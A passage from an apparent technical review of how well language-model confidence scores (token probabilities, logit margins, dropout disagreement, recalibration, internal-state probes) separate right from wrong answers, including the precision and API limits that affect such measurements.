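The whole response did better than the answer tokens for four of the five models and equally well for DeepSeek. Its advantage over a constant was modest, at most 0.031, and is slightly overstated because the correction uses the test questions. The results still support the claim that the reasoning contains information that the answer tokens have largely lost.

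That information seems to build up gradually. When Ma and colleagues plotted Llama-3.1-8B's average token probability across its GSM8K responses, right and wrong responses started out alike and then diverged. Word choice also differs between right and wrong responses. Hwang and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model gave "Wait" an average probability of 26% at the start of each new paragraph of reasoning in responses that ended in a wrong answer, and 15% in those that ended in a right one.

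### Tracing the tokens behind an answer

Averaging log-probabilities over the whole response gives a connecting word as much weight as a key number. Li and colleagues tried to select only the tokens on which the answer depends. Their method uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. These weights come from many components called attention heads.

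The method starts at the answer and works backwards:

1. For each answer token, it takes the 16 attention heads whose weights are most concentrated, and uses them to choose up to three influential earlier tokens.
2. It repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning. The result is the attention chain.
3. It keeps at most ten tokens from the chain, choosing those whose logits most resemble those of the answer tokens.
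4. It replaces one of these tokens at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and adds up the probability of the original answer over all the versions. There were about seven versions on average, including the original.

Suppose a model writes "12 × 7 = 84" and then answers 84, giving 84 a probability of 0.80 in the calculation and 0.999 in the answer. If the chain contains only the 84 from the calculation, the original version contributes 0.80 × 0.999, or about 0.80, to the final confidence in 84. A version with 74 in the calculation adds almost nothing, because the model would then rarely answer 84. The final confidence is therefore about 0.80, which reflects the model's uncertainty in the calculation.

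Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so accuracy was always 50%.

| Score | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, MATH | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, arithmetic | 0.494 | 0.481 | 0.609 | 0.742 |
| Whole response, arithmetic | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Attention chain | 0.336 | 0.258 | 0.613 | 0.695 |
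| Answer consistency, five samples | 0.289 | 0.158 | 0.664 | 0.795 |

The attention chain lowered ECE substantially but didn't improve the ranking on GSM8K. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, it ranked answers worse than the answer tokens did. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it cut ECE from 0.446 to 0.242 but raised AUROC only from 0.650 to 0.667. Multiplying in the probabilities of extra tokens lowers every score, which helps ECE when the scores are too high. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have had an ECE of zero on these balanced sets, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

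The attention step made a small difference. In a test with three of the smaller models, skipping it and choosing tokens by similarity alone lowered average AUROC by 0.010 to 0.018. The method's main advantage over answer consistency is that it needs less compute.

These results also limit the conclusion from GSMHard, because the best choice of tokens depends on the model and the task. Averaging over the whole response ranked answers about as well as using only the answer tokens on GSM8K, but worse on MATH and BBH, where it scored 0.593 against 0.650.

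### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, but Ma and colleagues used it after training to see how easily small disturbances changed a model's prediction. They first had the model write its response without dropout. They then ran the model over that same text several times with dropout on and recorded the probabilities at each answer token.

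If P<sub>t</sub> is the distribution at a token in run *t*, P̄ is the average over all *T* runs, and *H* is entropy, a measure of spread, the disagreement is

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

Suppose one run gives 42 a probability of 0.99 and 36 a probability of 0.01, and another run gives the reverse. Each run is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056. Averaging their probabilities gives an even split, which has an entropy of 0.693. The disagreement is the difference between these entropies, 0.637, and the confidence score is 1 minus the disagreement, or 0.363. If the second run had matched the first, the disagreement would have been 0 and the confidence 1. For an answer of several tokens, the method averages the scores of its tokens.

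Individual runs remained about equally sharp, while the entropy of their average rose and levelled off after about five runs. Dropout can therefore reveal uncertainty that does not appear in any single run. The method had the lowest ECE for all five models on GSMHard, but in only one of ten cases on the two easier datasets.

The method's success on GSMHard depended a lot on tuning. Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset from three options, using 100 labelled questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased ECE on those questions from 0.159 to 0.510. A higher rate produces more disagreement and so lowers confidence, much as a higher temperature does. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on GSMHard, where they were less accurate, than on the other two datasets.

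The Brier scores are also less favourable. On GSMHard, the dropout scores had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast for four of the five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.252, compared with 0.228 for the constant. Anyone with 100 labelled questions could also use them to recalibrate the answer probabilities without extra runs.

### What recalibration recovered

Ma and colleagues recalibrated the answer-token average with isotonic regression and with temperature scaling. Isotonic regression lowered ECE in all 15 combinations, by 38% to 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.091. About 50 labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. GSMHard needed fewer than GSM8K because it is harder, so a sample of the same size contains more mistakes to learn from. Llama-3.1-8B would make about 32 mistakes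 on 50 GSMHard questions and about nine on 50 GSM8K questions.

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an abstract describing a closely similar study, concludes that recalibration "can recover useful signals" from poorly calibrated scores. But a fall in ECE can't establish this, as the constant-forecast test showed. For example, Platt scaling reduced DeepSeek's ECE for P(True) on SVAMP from 0.241 to 0.013, but the fitted slope was only 0.022, so raising the log-odds of "True" from 0 to 10 would change the recalibrated confidence only from 0.70 to 0.74. The model's accuracy was 73%, so recalibration had replaced the score with something close to the base rate.

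Qwen3-4B's answer tokens are an even harder case. On all three datasets, their ECE matched the model's error rate to within 0.001. On GSMHard, where the error rate was 0.299, both ECE and the Brier score were 0.298, so nearly every answer must have had a confidence of almost exactly 1. The table compares Brier scores before and after recalibration with those of the constant forecast.

| Model and dataset | Raw | Isotonic | Temperature | Constant |
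|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Recalibration recovered some signal for Llama-3.1-8B, since the model's Brier score after recalibration was clearly lower than that of a constant prediction. Temperature scaling also helped this model on GSMHard, with a Brier score of 0.219 against 0.228. For Qwen3-4B, neither method beat the constant prediction, so recalibration recovered little beyond the base rate.

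Qwen3-4B's answer logits may still have separated right from wrong answers a little. After temperature scaling, ECE on GSMHard remained at 0.131. If this error was all overconfidence, subtracting 0.131 from every probability would lower the Brier score from 0.210 to about 0.193, which beats the constant.

Isotonic regression may have missed this signal because it uses only the order of the raw averages. Temperature scaling, applied here to each token's whole distribution, can change that order. With only 400 test questions, the difference is weak evidence at most, and without AUROC for both sets of scores, we can't tell whether this explanation is right.

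### Using a correction on other data

Ma and colleagues also applied each correction to a dataset or model other than the one it was fitted on. The table shows how much each correction changed the ECE of the answer-token average compared with no correction, so negative values are improvements. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen is Qwen3-4B.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
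| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

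Corrections fitted on GSM8K helped on GSMHard, while those fitted on GSMHard usually did harm on GSM8K. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on the other dataset, would produce the same asymmetry. Llama is right 82% of the time on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard. Giving every GSMHard answer a confidence of 0.82 would lower the ECE from 0.62 to 0.47, while giving every GSM8K answer a confidence of 0.35 would raise it from 0.17 to 0.47. The GSM8K correction helps on GSMHard because the raw scores there were even further from the actual accuracy.

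Some of the improvements from using one model's temperature on another are just as misleading. On GSM8K, Llama needed a temperature of 1.82 and Qwen needed 3.90. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose to 0.824, exactly its accuracy, so its confidence must have fallen almost to 0 for every answer as the high temperature spread the probability over the whole vocabulary. Qwen's GSMHard temperature had a similar effect on Llama's GSMHard answers, but ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.304 because most of those answers were wrong. The Brier score was 0.306, still well above the constant's 0.228.

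### Hard questions and wrong responses

The results so far compare answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* also compared responses to the same question. It tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics from 2024 and 2025 and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It used four measures of certainty, each computed from the 20 most likely tokens at every position, with probabilities p₁ (the highest) to p₂₀:

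- **Maximum log-probability** is log p₁.
- **Negative entropy** is the sum of p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub> over the 20 tokens, and is higher when the probability is more concentrated.
- **Self-certainty** is the average of −log p<sub>j</sub>, and is high when the less likely candidates have very low probabilities.
- **Logit gap** is log p₁ − log p₂₀, the margin of the top token over the twentieth.

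Each response's score was the average over all its tokens. In the table, the score for different questions is the probability that, given two questions with different success rates, the model has higher average certainty on the one it gets right more often. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Responses to the same question (AUROC) | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
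| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

This difference appeared in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, but it comes partly from the choice of questions. The first column can only include questions with both right and wrong responses. The second also includes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easier to tell apart. When both columns used the same questions, the logit gap's score for different questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The remaining difference between the columns was no longer statistically clear for the logit gap or self-certainty, but it was for the other two measures.

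A signal can therefore have a high AUROC but be weak at choosing between responses to the same question. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.799 when the study pooled all the responses, but 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions. For pairs from the same question, its AUROC was only 0.583.

The two kinds of information also appear in different parts of the response. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as the whole response did, but the opening was almost no help in telling which response to a question was right. That information was concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, the logit gap over the answer tokens alone separated right from wrong responses better than the gap over the reasoning did. The answer-token gap had an average AUROC of 0.633 across all five models, so it can still carry some signal even when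 the answer tokens' probabilities are close to 1.

A confidence score can also reflect the length of a response. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) had a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters write 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, and scored each solution by its lowest average certainty over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. Longer solutions have more stretches in which certainty can dip, so they tend to score lower. The score separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Preferring shorter solutions did better on MATH500, at 0.715, and about as well on GSM8K, at 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance. The test covered only one small model, but it shows why a confidence score for long responses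 needs to be compared with length.

In practice, token certainty is better suited to deciding which questions need more responses than to picking the best response. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested a system that uses it for both. The system used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of each response to judge a question's difficulty and decide how many responses to generate. It used certainty over the last 500 tokens to weight the responses' votes on the final answer. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses to every question, the system generated 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%. The saving came entirely from judging difficulty. Weighting the votes added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on average and helped four of the five models.

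## Whether the remaining differences can be measured

A model's scores can look identical because its margins no longer differ, or because the reporting software rounds the differences away or leaves out the rival answers. Better measurement can recover the differences only if they were lost in reporting.

### Rounding

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, with margins of 8 and 14.

| Quantity | Margin of 8 | Margin of 14 |
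|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.999665 | 0.9999992 |
| The same, to three decimals | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Log-probability of the top answer | −0.000335 | −0.0000008 |
| Log-probability of the runner-up | −8.000 | −14.000 |

For every margin above 7.6, the top answer's probability rounds to 1.000 at three decimals, and its log-probability rounds to zero. The runner-up's log-probability still differs widely between the two questions, even if the software rounds it to a whole number.

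In practice, anyone who had saved only whole percentages could not have found GPT-4o's best threshold in the medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues.

### Sixteen-bit numbers

Log-probabilities can lose precision before they are printed. Many models compute in 16-bit formats, usually float16 or bfloat16, which save memory by storing fewer digits. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of sizes than float16 but has fewer digits. In both, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so large numbers are stored more coarsely than small ones.

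| Format | Gap just below 1 | Margin above which the probability becomes exactly 1 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 6.2 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 8.3 | 0.016 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 17.3 | 0.000002 |

In bfloat16, margins of 8 and 14 both round to a probability of exactly 1, so printing more decimals doesn't help. Float16 stores the first as 0.9995 and the second as 1. Even float32 rounds the probabilities for margins of 18 and 24 to 1.

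Logits lose much less to rounding. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so logits of 24.07 and 17.05 become 24.125 and 17, and the margin changes from 7.02 to 7.125. An error of that size barely matters when margins vary by several units. Rounding does create ties, however, because the margin between two logits in this range can take at most 128 values.

It is best to store the logit or log-probability of every candidate token, not just the probability of the top one. Software should convert the logits to 32-bit floats before applying the softmax, although this can't restore digits already lost in the model's own arithmetic.

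### Missing rivals

Users of a commercial model see only what the provider's interface returns. According to OpenAI's technical reference page *Create chat completion*, users can request up to 20 top tokens at each position but may receive fewer. A newer version of the page, with examples that use GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same limit. The limit was five when OpenAI published *Using logprobs* (2023).

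If a rival is missing from the list, we know only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Suppose A has a log-probability of −0.001, the twentieth token has −11, and C doesn't appear. The margin of A over C is then at least 10.999, but it could be 11 or 25. Treating C's probability as zero creates false ties, which are also a risk in the benchmark by Müller's group. Recording the margin as "at least 10.999" avoids a false value but doesn't show how such questions rank against one another.

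Placeholder values can cause larger errors. When the token a model wrote isn't among the 20 most likely, OpenAI reports its log-probability as −9999. In a 500-token response, one placeholder lowers the average log-probability by about 20.

### Models that return no log-probabilities

OpenAI's most capable models may not return log-probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so their log-probabilities are available only when they answer without reasoning.

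The reference pages don't always match what a model returns. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 returned a log-probability for the top token but gave a server error when they requested two or more. The top token's probability alone is a poor substitute for the margin, because subtracting it from 1 gives the combined share of all other tokens, which may include a line break or another way of writing the same answer.

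Google first made log-probabilities available and later began withholding them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives per token. In the worked example, a model labels a lukewarm restaurant review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, ahead of "Positive" at −4.8219. Dong suggests sending a case to a person when the difference between the top two log-probabilities is small. That difference is the margin used here.

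Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 models had begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and the reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Google Cloud's reference still defines the log-probability settings, but a given model may not support them.

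Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models, but it ignores both log-probability settings, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a program has to check whether the response includes log-probabilities.

### The same answers after different prompts

Researchers who run an open model themselves can read every logit, but they still have to choose the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this choice affects comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, giving 20 pairings of model and question set with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

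Kim and Kang first had each model give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then placed the same guesses after different prompts and recomputed the geometric average of the answer tokens' probabilities. The stated probabilities and correctness labels stayed fixed, so the stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 under every prompt.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | Lead of stated confidence |
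|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| The same, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | −0.019 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability | 0.757 | −0.055 |

Of the two kinds of confidence, stated confidence appeared to rank answers better with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. Ignoring direction, the two kinds differed in AUROC by an average of 0.145 with the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.189. For ECE, the difference was 0.304 and the switch changed it by 0.287. On each measure, which method was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

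Switching from the bare question to the original prompt also raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732, turning apparent underconfidence into overconfidence. The average was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

Rescaling can't explain the change in AUROC, which went in the same direction in all 20 combinations. AUROC probably changed because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence. A short answer therefore gets a low probability partly because of its format, and the size of that effect varies from question to question. The instruction to give only a short guess accounts for most of the improvement, which is consistent with this explanation.

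A prompt can also raise the token probabilities of answers written under it more than those of other answers. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by asking only for a short guess. The two sets had almost the same average token probability when scored after the question alone, but the answers written under the original prompt averaged 0.187 higher when both sets were scored after that prompt. A threshold chosen for a model's own answers may therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

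Other measurement choices mattered less. With the bare question as the starting point, a stricter rule for marking answers correct changed the ECE difference by 0.181, using only the first token's probability changed it by 0.054, and other ways of estimating ECE changed it by at most 0.027. The effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so model size wasn't the main cause either.

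Results were more robust to prompt changes when the models saw the options and replied with a letter. Changing the prompt then moved the AUROC difference by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method was better. This makes the earlier multiple-choice rankings easier to trust than rankings based on free-text answers. Calibration was less stable for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE difference moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

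Stated confidence also has measurement problems. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard spelling raised confidence by 0.114.

No single prompt gives a definitive measure of the model's confidence. For a system that decides whether to show its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend using the token probability measured with the prompt that produced the answer. Any threshold or recalibration should use the same prompt, because corrections fitted with one prompt didn't carry over to the other.

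### Information inside the model

Even a perfectly recorded margin may leave out information the model has computed. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in nine chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. It used five sets of 10,000 four-option questions.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds updates to a running list of numbers from which the model finally computes its logits. Eusebi and colleagues recorded the updates from one kind of component, the multilayer perceptron, at the last token of the prompt. Writing the update from layer k as m<sub>k</sub>, the running sum after layer ℓ is

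$$s_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} m_k$$

They described the path of this sum with eleven measures per layer. One of them, coherence, compares the distance from start to finish with the length of the path:

$$\text{coherence}_\ell = \frac{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \lVert m_k \rVert}$$

Two updates of equal length give a coherence of 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they cancel out. Other measures track whether an update reinforces or opposes the running sum, and how early the sum points in its final direction.

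A logistic regression probe learned to predict mistakes from these measures and from each measure multiplied by the model's output confidence. The table compares it with output confidence alone, a probe that used only the path, and a more flexible classifier that used the model's full internal states. The figures are AURC on held-out questions (lower is better).

| Model and task | Output confidence | Path only | Path and confidence | Full internal states |
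|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.505 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing summaries | 0.422 | 0.218 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| DeepSeek-7B, reading comprehension | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.069 |

The main probe did better than output confidence in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. The gains were largest where output confidence ranked answers worst, and small or absent where it already worked well.

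Eusebi and colleagues also sorted the answers into bands of similar output confidence and computed AUROC within each band. Outside the top band, output confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6, close to chance. The probe did better in nearly every band.

The low AUROC of output confidence doesn't by itself show that information is missing. Answers in a narrow band have similar confidence by construction, so even an ideal score can't rank them well. For a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over a band of width *w* centred on *c*,

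$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{12\,c(1-c)}$$

This gives 0.54 for a band from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.68 for a band from 0.9 to 1, so perfect calibration would produce much the same pattern. The probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers within the same bands is better evidence.

That result shows that the model's internal states predict mistakes that the top probability doesn't, but the full set of answer logits may contain the same information. The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions per task, while output confidence involved no training and ignored how the remaining probability was divided. The probe may also have learned which subjects are hard, or corrected for a preference for certain answer letters. A classifier trained on the same labels with only the four logits as input would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't compare the probe with one.

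The group also compared right and wrong answers with nearly equal output confidence. In one pair from Qwen2.5-14B, both at about 0.97, the running sum for the wrong answer already pointed in its final direction in the first third of the layers, while the sum for the right answer did not. For Llama-3.2-3B, the group averaged over 100 pairs in which the two probabilities differed by at most 0.02. That is a loose match near the top of the scale, where probabilities of 0.979 and 0.999 qualify even though their log-odds are 3.8 and 6.9. The group also chose the pairs that the probe separated best, so these pairs illustrate how the probe works but don't test it.

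The probe needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used on closed models. It also needs labelled examples for each model and task. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, it beat output confidence in only some cases.

### Checks for lost readings

The simplest check is to count the distinct scores and the share of answers at the most common one. If 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones print as 1.000, and the rest have lower scores, then 76% of the pairs of right and wrong answers tie. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.575 if the pairs with two lower scores split evenly. The ties contribute 0.38 of that, but recovering the lost digits could change their contribution to anything from 0 to 0.76, so the true AUROC could lie anywhere between 0.195 and 0.955.

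If there are many ties, the next step is to recover the margins and plot them separately for right and wrong answers. Answers whose probabilities all look like 1 may separate into two groups by margin. The plot can also reveal measurement faults, since margins in steps of 0.125 suggest bfloat16 logits and a spike at one extreme value suggests that the software filled in values for missing competing tokens.

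AUROC should be computed from the margins within the most confident band, since most of a sharply overconfident model's answers fall there. AUROC over all answers can be high because of a few obviously doubtful cases. Defining the band by rank, such as the most confident half, helps because a narrow band of probabilities would limit AUROC even for a good score.

The band must also contain enough mistakes. With 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a score with no information would get an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of samples, so a result of 0.58 could easily be chance. If AUROC stays close to 0.5 when there are several hundred mistakes, few ties, and margins computed with the prompt that produced the answers, the margin probably carries little information about which of these answers are wrong. Classifiers trained separately on all the candidate logits and on the internal states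 can then show whether that information is available elsewhere in the model.

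## Whether recovered estimates hold on new data and improve decisions

A margin that separates right answers from wrong ones on one test set is useful only if it also does so on new questions and improves decisions. Choosing which cases to review requires only that the margin still rank answers well on new data. Using a fixed threshold also requires the margin's scale to stay stable, and weighing the harm from possible errors requires calibrated probabilities.

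### What each use requires

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 50 of a model's 500 answers and gets the 50 with the smallest margins. The selection depends only on how the answers rank by margin, so if a software update raises every margin by 3, the reviewer still gets the same 50.

A fixed threshold would become unreliable after that update. Suppose a system accepts answers with a margin above 10 because 90% of such answers were right in testing. After the update, answers that used to have a margin of 7 also pass, so the accepted answers become less accurate even though the ranking hasn't changed.

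Decisions based on expected score require the probability itself. Under the scoring rule used earlier (1 point for a correct answer, a loss of *c* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), answering with a probability *p* of being right scores p − (1 − p)c on average. Answering is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 when c is 4 and 0.95 when c is 19. If abstaining loses *h* points because a person has to handle the case, the threshold falls to (c − h)/(1 + c), which is 0.7 when c is 4 and h is 0.5.

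When the stakes are the same in every case, a threshold fitted on labelled examples is enough, as with the thresholds Plaut et al. chose using 20 questions. When the stakes vary, the probabilities have to be accurate across the whole scale. For example, a wrong drug dose is more harmful than a wrong opening time, so the same system would need a different threshold for each.

Calibration can fail on new data even if the ranking survives. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right in testing but only 50% are right on harder questions, while the scores of right answers and of wrong answers keep the same distributions. AUROC doesn't change, but the overall odds of being right fall from 4 to 1 to even, and the odds at every score fall by the same factor of four. A score that used to correspond to a 0.9 probability of being right now corresponds to 0.69. With c = 4, a system that still treats it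 as 0.9 would answer and lose 0.54 points on average. Subtracting log 4 (about 1.39) from the log-odds would fully correct the probabilities. If the scores also separate right from wrong answers less well on the new questions, no such correction can restore the ranking.

### A real signal that loses to a constant

A score can rank cases better than chance and still be too weak to use as a probability. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. For 554 placements by GPT-4.1, they read the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at the point where the model named a piece by number, and fitted one temperature on separate data. They also asked GPT-4.1, in a separate request, to state a probability for each piece. The table adds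 a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy (296 of 554 placements correct).

| Confidence score | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| After scaling with T = 16.5 | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Stated probability | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Constant | 0.534 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.249 |

An AUROC of 0.644 with this many cases is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the signal was real. Temperature scaling also brought average confidence almost exactly into line with accuracy. But the scaled probabilities still had a worse Brier score than the constant, and even than always predicting 0.5, which scores 0.25 and requires no labels.

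Subtracting the average excess of 0.438 from every raw score instead might have done slightly better. It gives a Brier score of 0.247, though this is a little optimistic because the correction uses the test answers. Even perfect recalibration would not have gained much more. With an AUROC of 0.644, it would reach a Brier score of only about 0.233, assuming the scores of right and wrong placements followed bell curves of equal width.

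The temperature of 16.5 is also hard to interpret. Many of the 24 pieces were missing from the list of 20 tokens, so Poelitz and colleagues gave each missing piece the same low score. If the other 23 pieces all had equal scores, their log-probabilities would have to be about 54 below the chosen piece's for it to keep a probability of 0.53 at this temperature. A token that far below would have a probability of about 10<sup>−23</sup> before scaling. The fixed score for missing pieces therefore probably had a large effect on the fitted temperature. It also affected the ranking, because a piece's scaled probability depended on how many of the other pieces were on the list. This may explain the small fall in AUROC, although the fall could also be due to chance.

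### What happened when people saw the uncertainty

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether such a weak signal helps people. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each placement or step in. Participants in the conditions below couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI system's messages. In one condition, the researchers added expressions of doubt to about half of the placements they knew were wrong. In another, they added doubt wherever GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were spread widely across the pieces.

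| Message | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, and doubt on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, and doubt based on the model's stated probabilities | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Well-placed doubt helped a lot, but doubt based on the model's own uncertainty mostly made people reject correct placements. Of the placements flagged this way, 69% were wrong, barely above the overall error rate of roughly 64% in this part of the study.

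Compared with descriptions alone, these flags lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 6.9 percentage points and of correct placements by 18.5 points. With 36% of placements correct, the flags would improve decisions overall only if accepting a wrong placement did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good. This threshold is rough because the flags' effect on how well people told correct placements from wrong ones was not statistically clear. The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences.

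### A temperature near 48 on medical questions

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher temperature. The study tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for correct answers but not for accurate confidence. The scores were confidences the model stated in its response, not log-probabilities, but they were just as overconfident. The goal was to accept a subset of answers that was at least 75% accurate.

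The fitted temperature of about 47.9 compressed the stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62, so a stated confidence of 0.9 became 0.51. Scaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so it didn't help find a more accurate subset. Even among the validation answers with a stated confidence of 1, only 66.6% were right.

This temperature also depends on how the software handles a confidence of exactly 1. Such a confidence has infinite log-odds, which no temperature can reduce, so the software must have replaced it with a slightly lower number. A result of 0.62 implies that this number was within about one ten-billionth of 1. Had the software used 0.9999 instead, a temperature of about 19 would have produced the same result. A very high temperature can therefore reflect this replacement as much as the model's overconfidence.

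Scaling could still improve a decision here. If the required probability is 0.75 (c = 3), answering every question with an accuracy of about 58% would lose 68 points per 100 questions. Relying on the raw confidences would mean answering nearly every question. The scaled confidences are all below 0.75, so relying on them would mean always abstaining, for a score of 0. The whole benefit comes from knowing that the model isn't accurate enough, so a constant forecast of 0.58 would work as well.

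Luo and colleagues also trained two versions whose confidence could reach the target on 1,272 validation questions. For a version rewarded for good calibration, a threshold of 0.95 gave 17 correct answers out of 21 in validation (81.0%) and 13 out of 18 on the test questions (72.2%). This drop is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because a system whose true accuracy was 75% would get 13 or fewer of 18 right almost half the time.

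The other version, rewarded for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, reached 78.9% accuracy on both sets (30 of 38 answers each time). A threshold with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least 30 of 38 right about 15% of the time. Thresholds that accept only 1% to 3% of answers need to be tested on much larger samples than these before anyone can rely on them.

### Rankings on unfamiliar questions

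Ranking by log-probability has an advantage on new data because it requires no training on the old data. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared log-probabilities with trained routers, which decide whether a small local model should handle a question or pass it to a larger one. Each router was a logistic regression trained on 1,000 labelled questions from MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam benchmark, to predict from a question's wording whether the small model would get it right. The log-probability score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the small model's answer.

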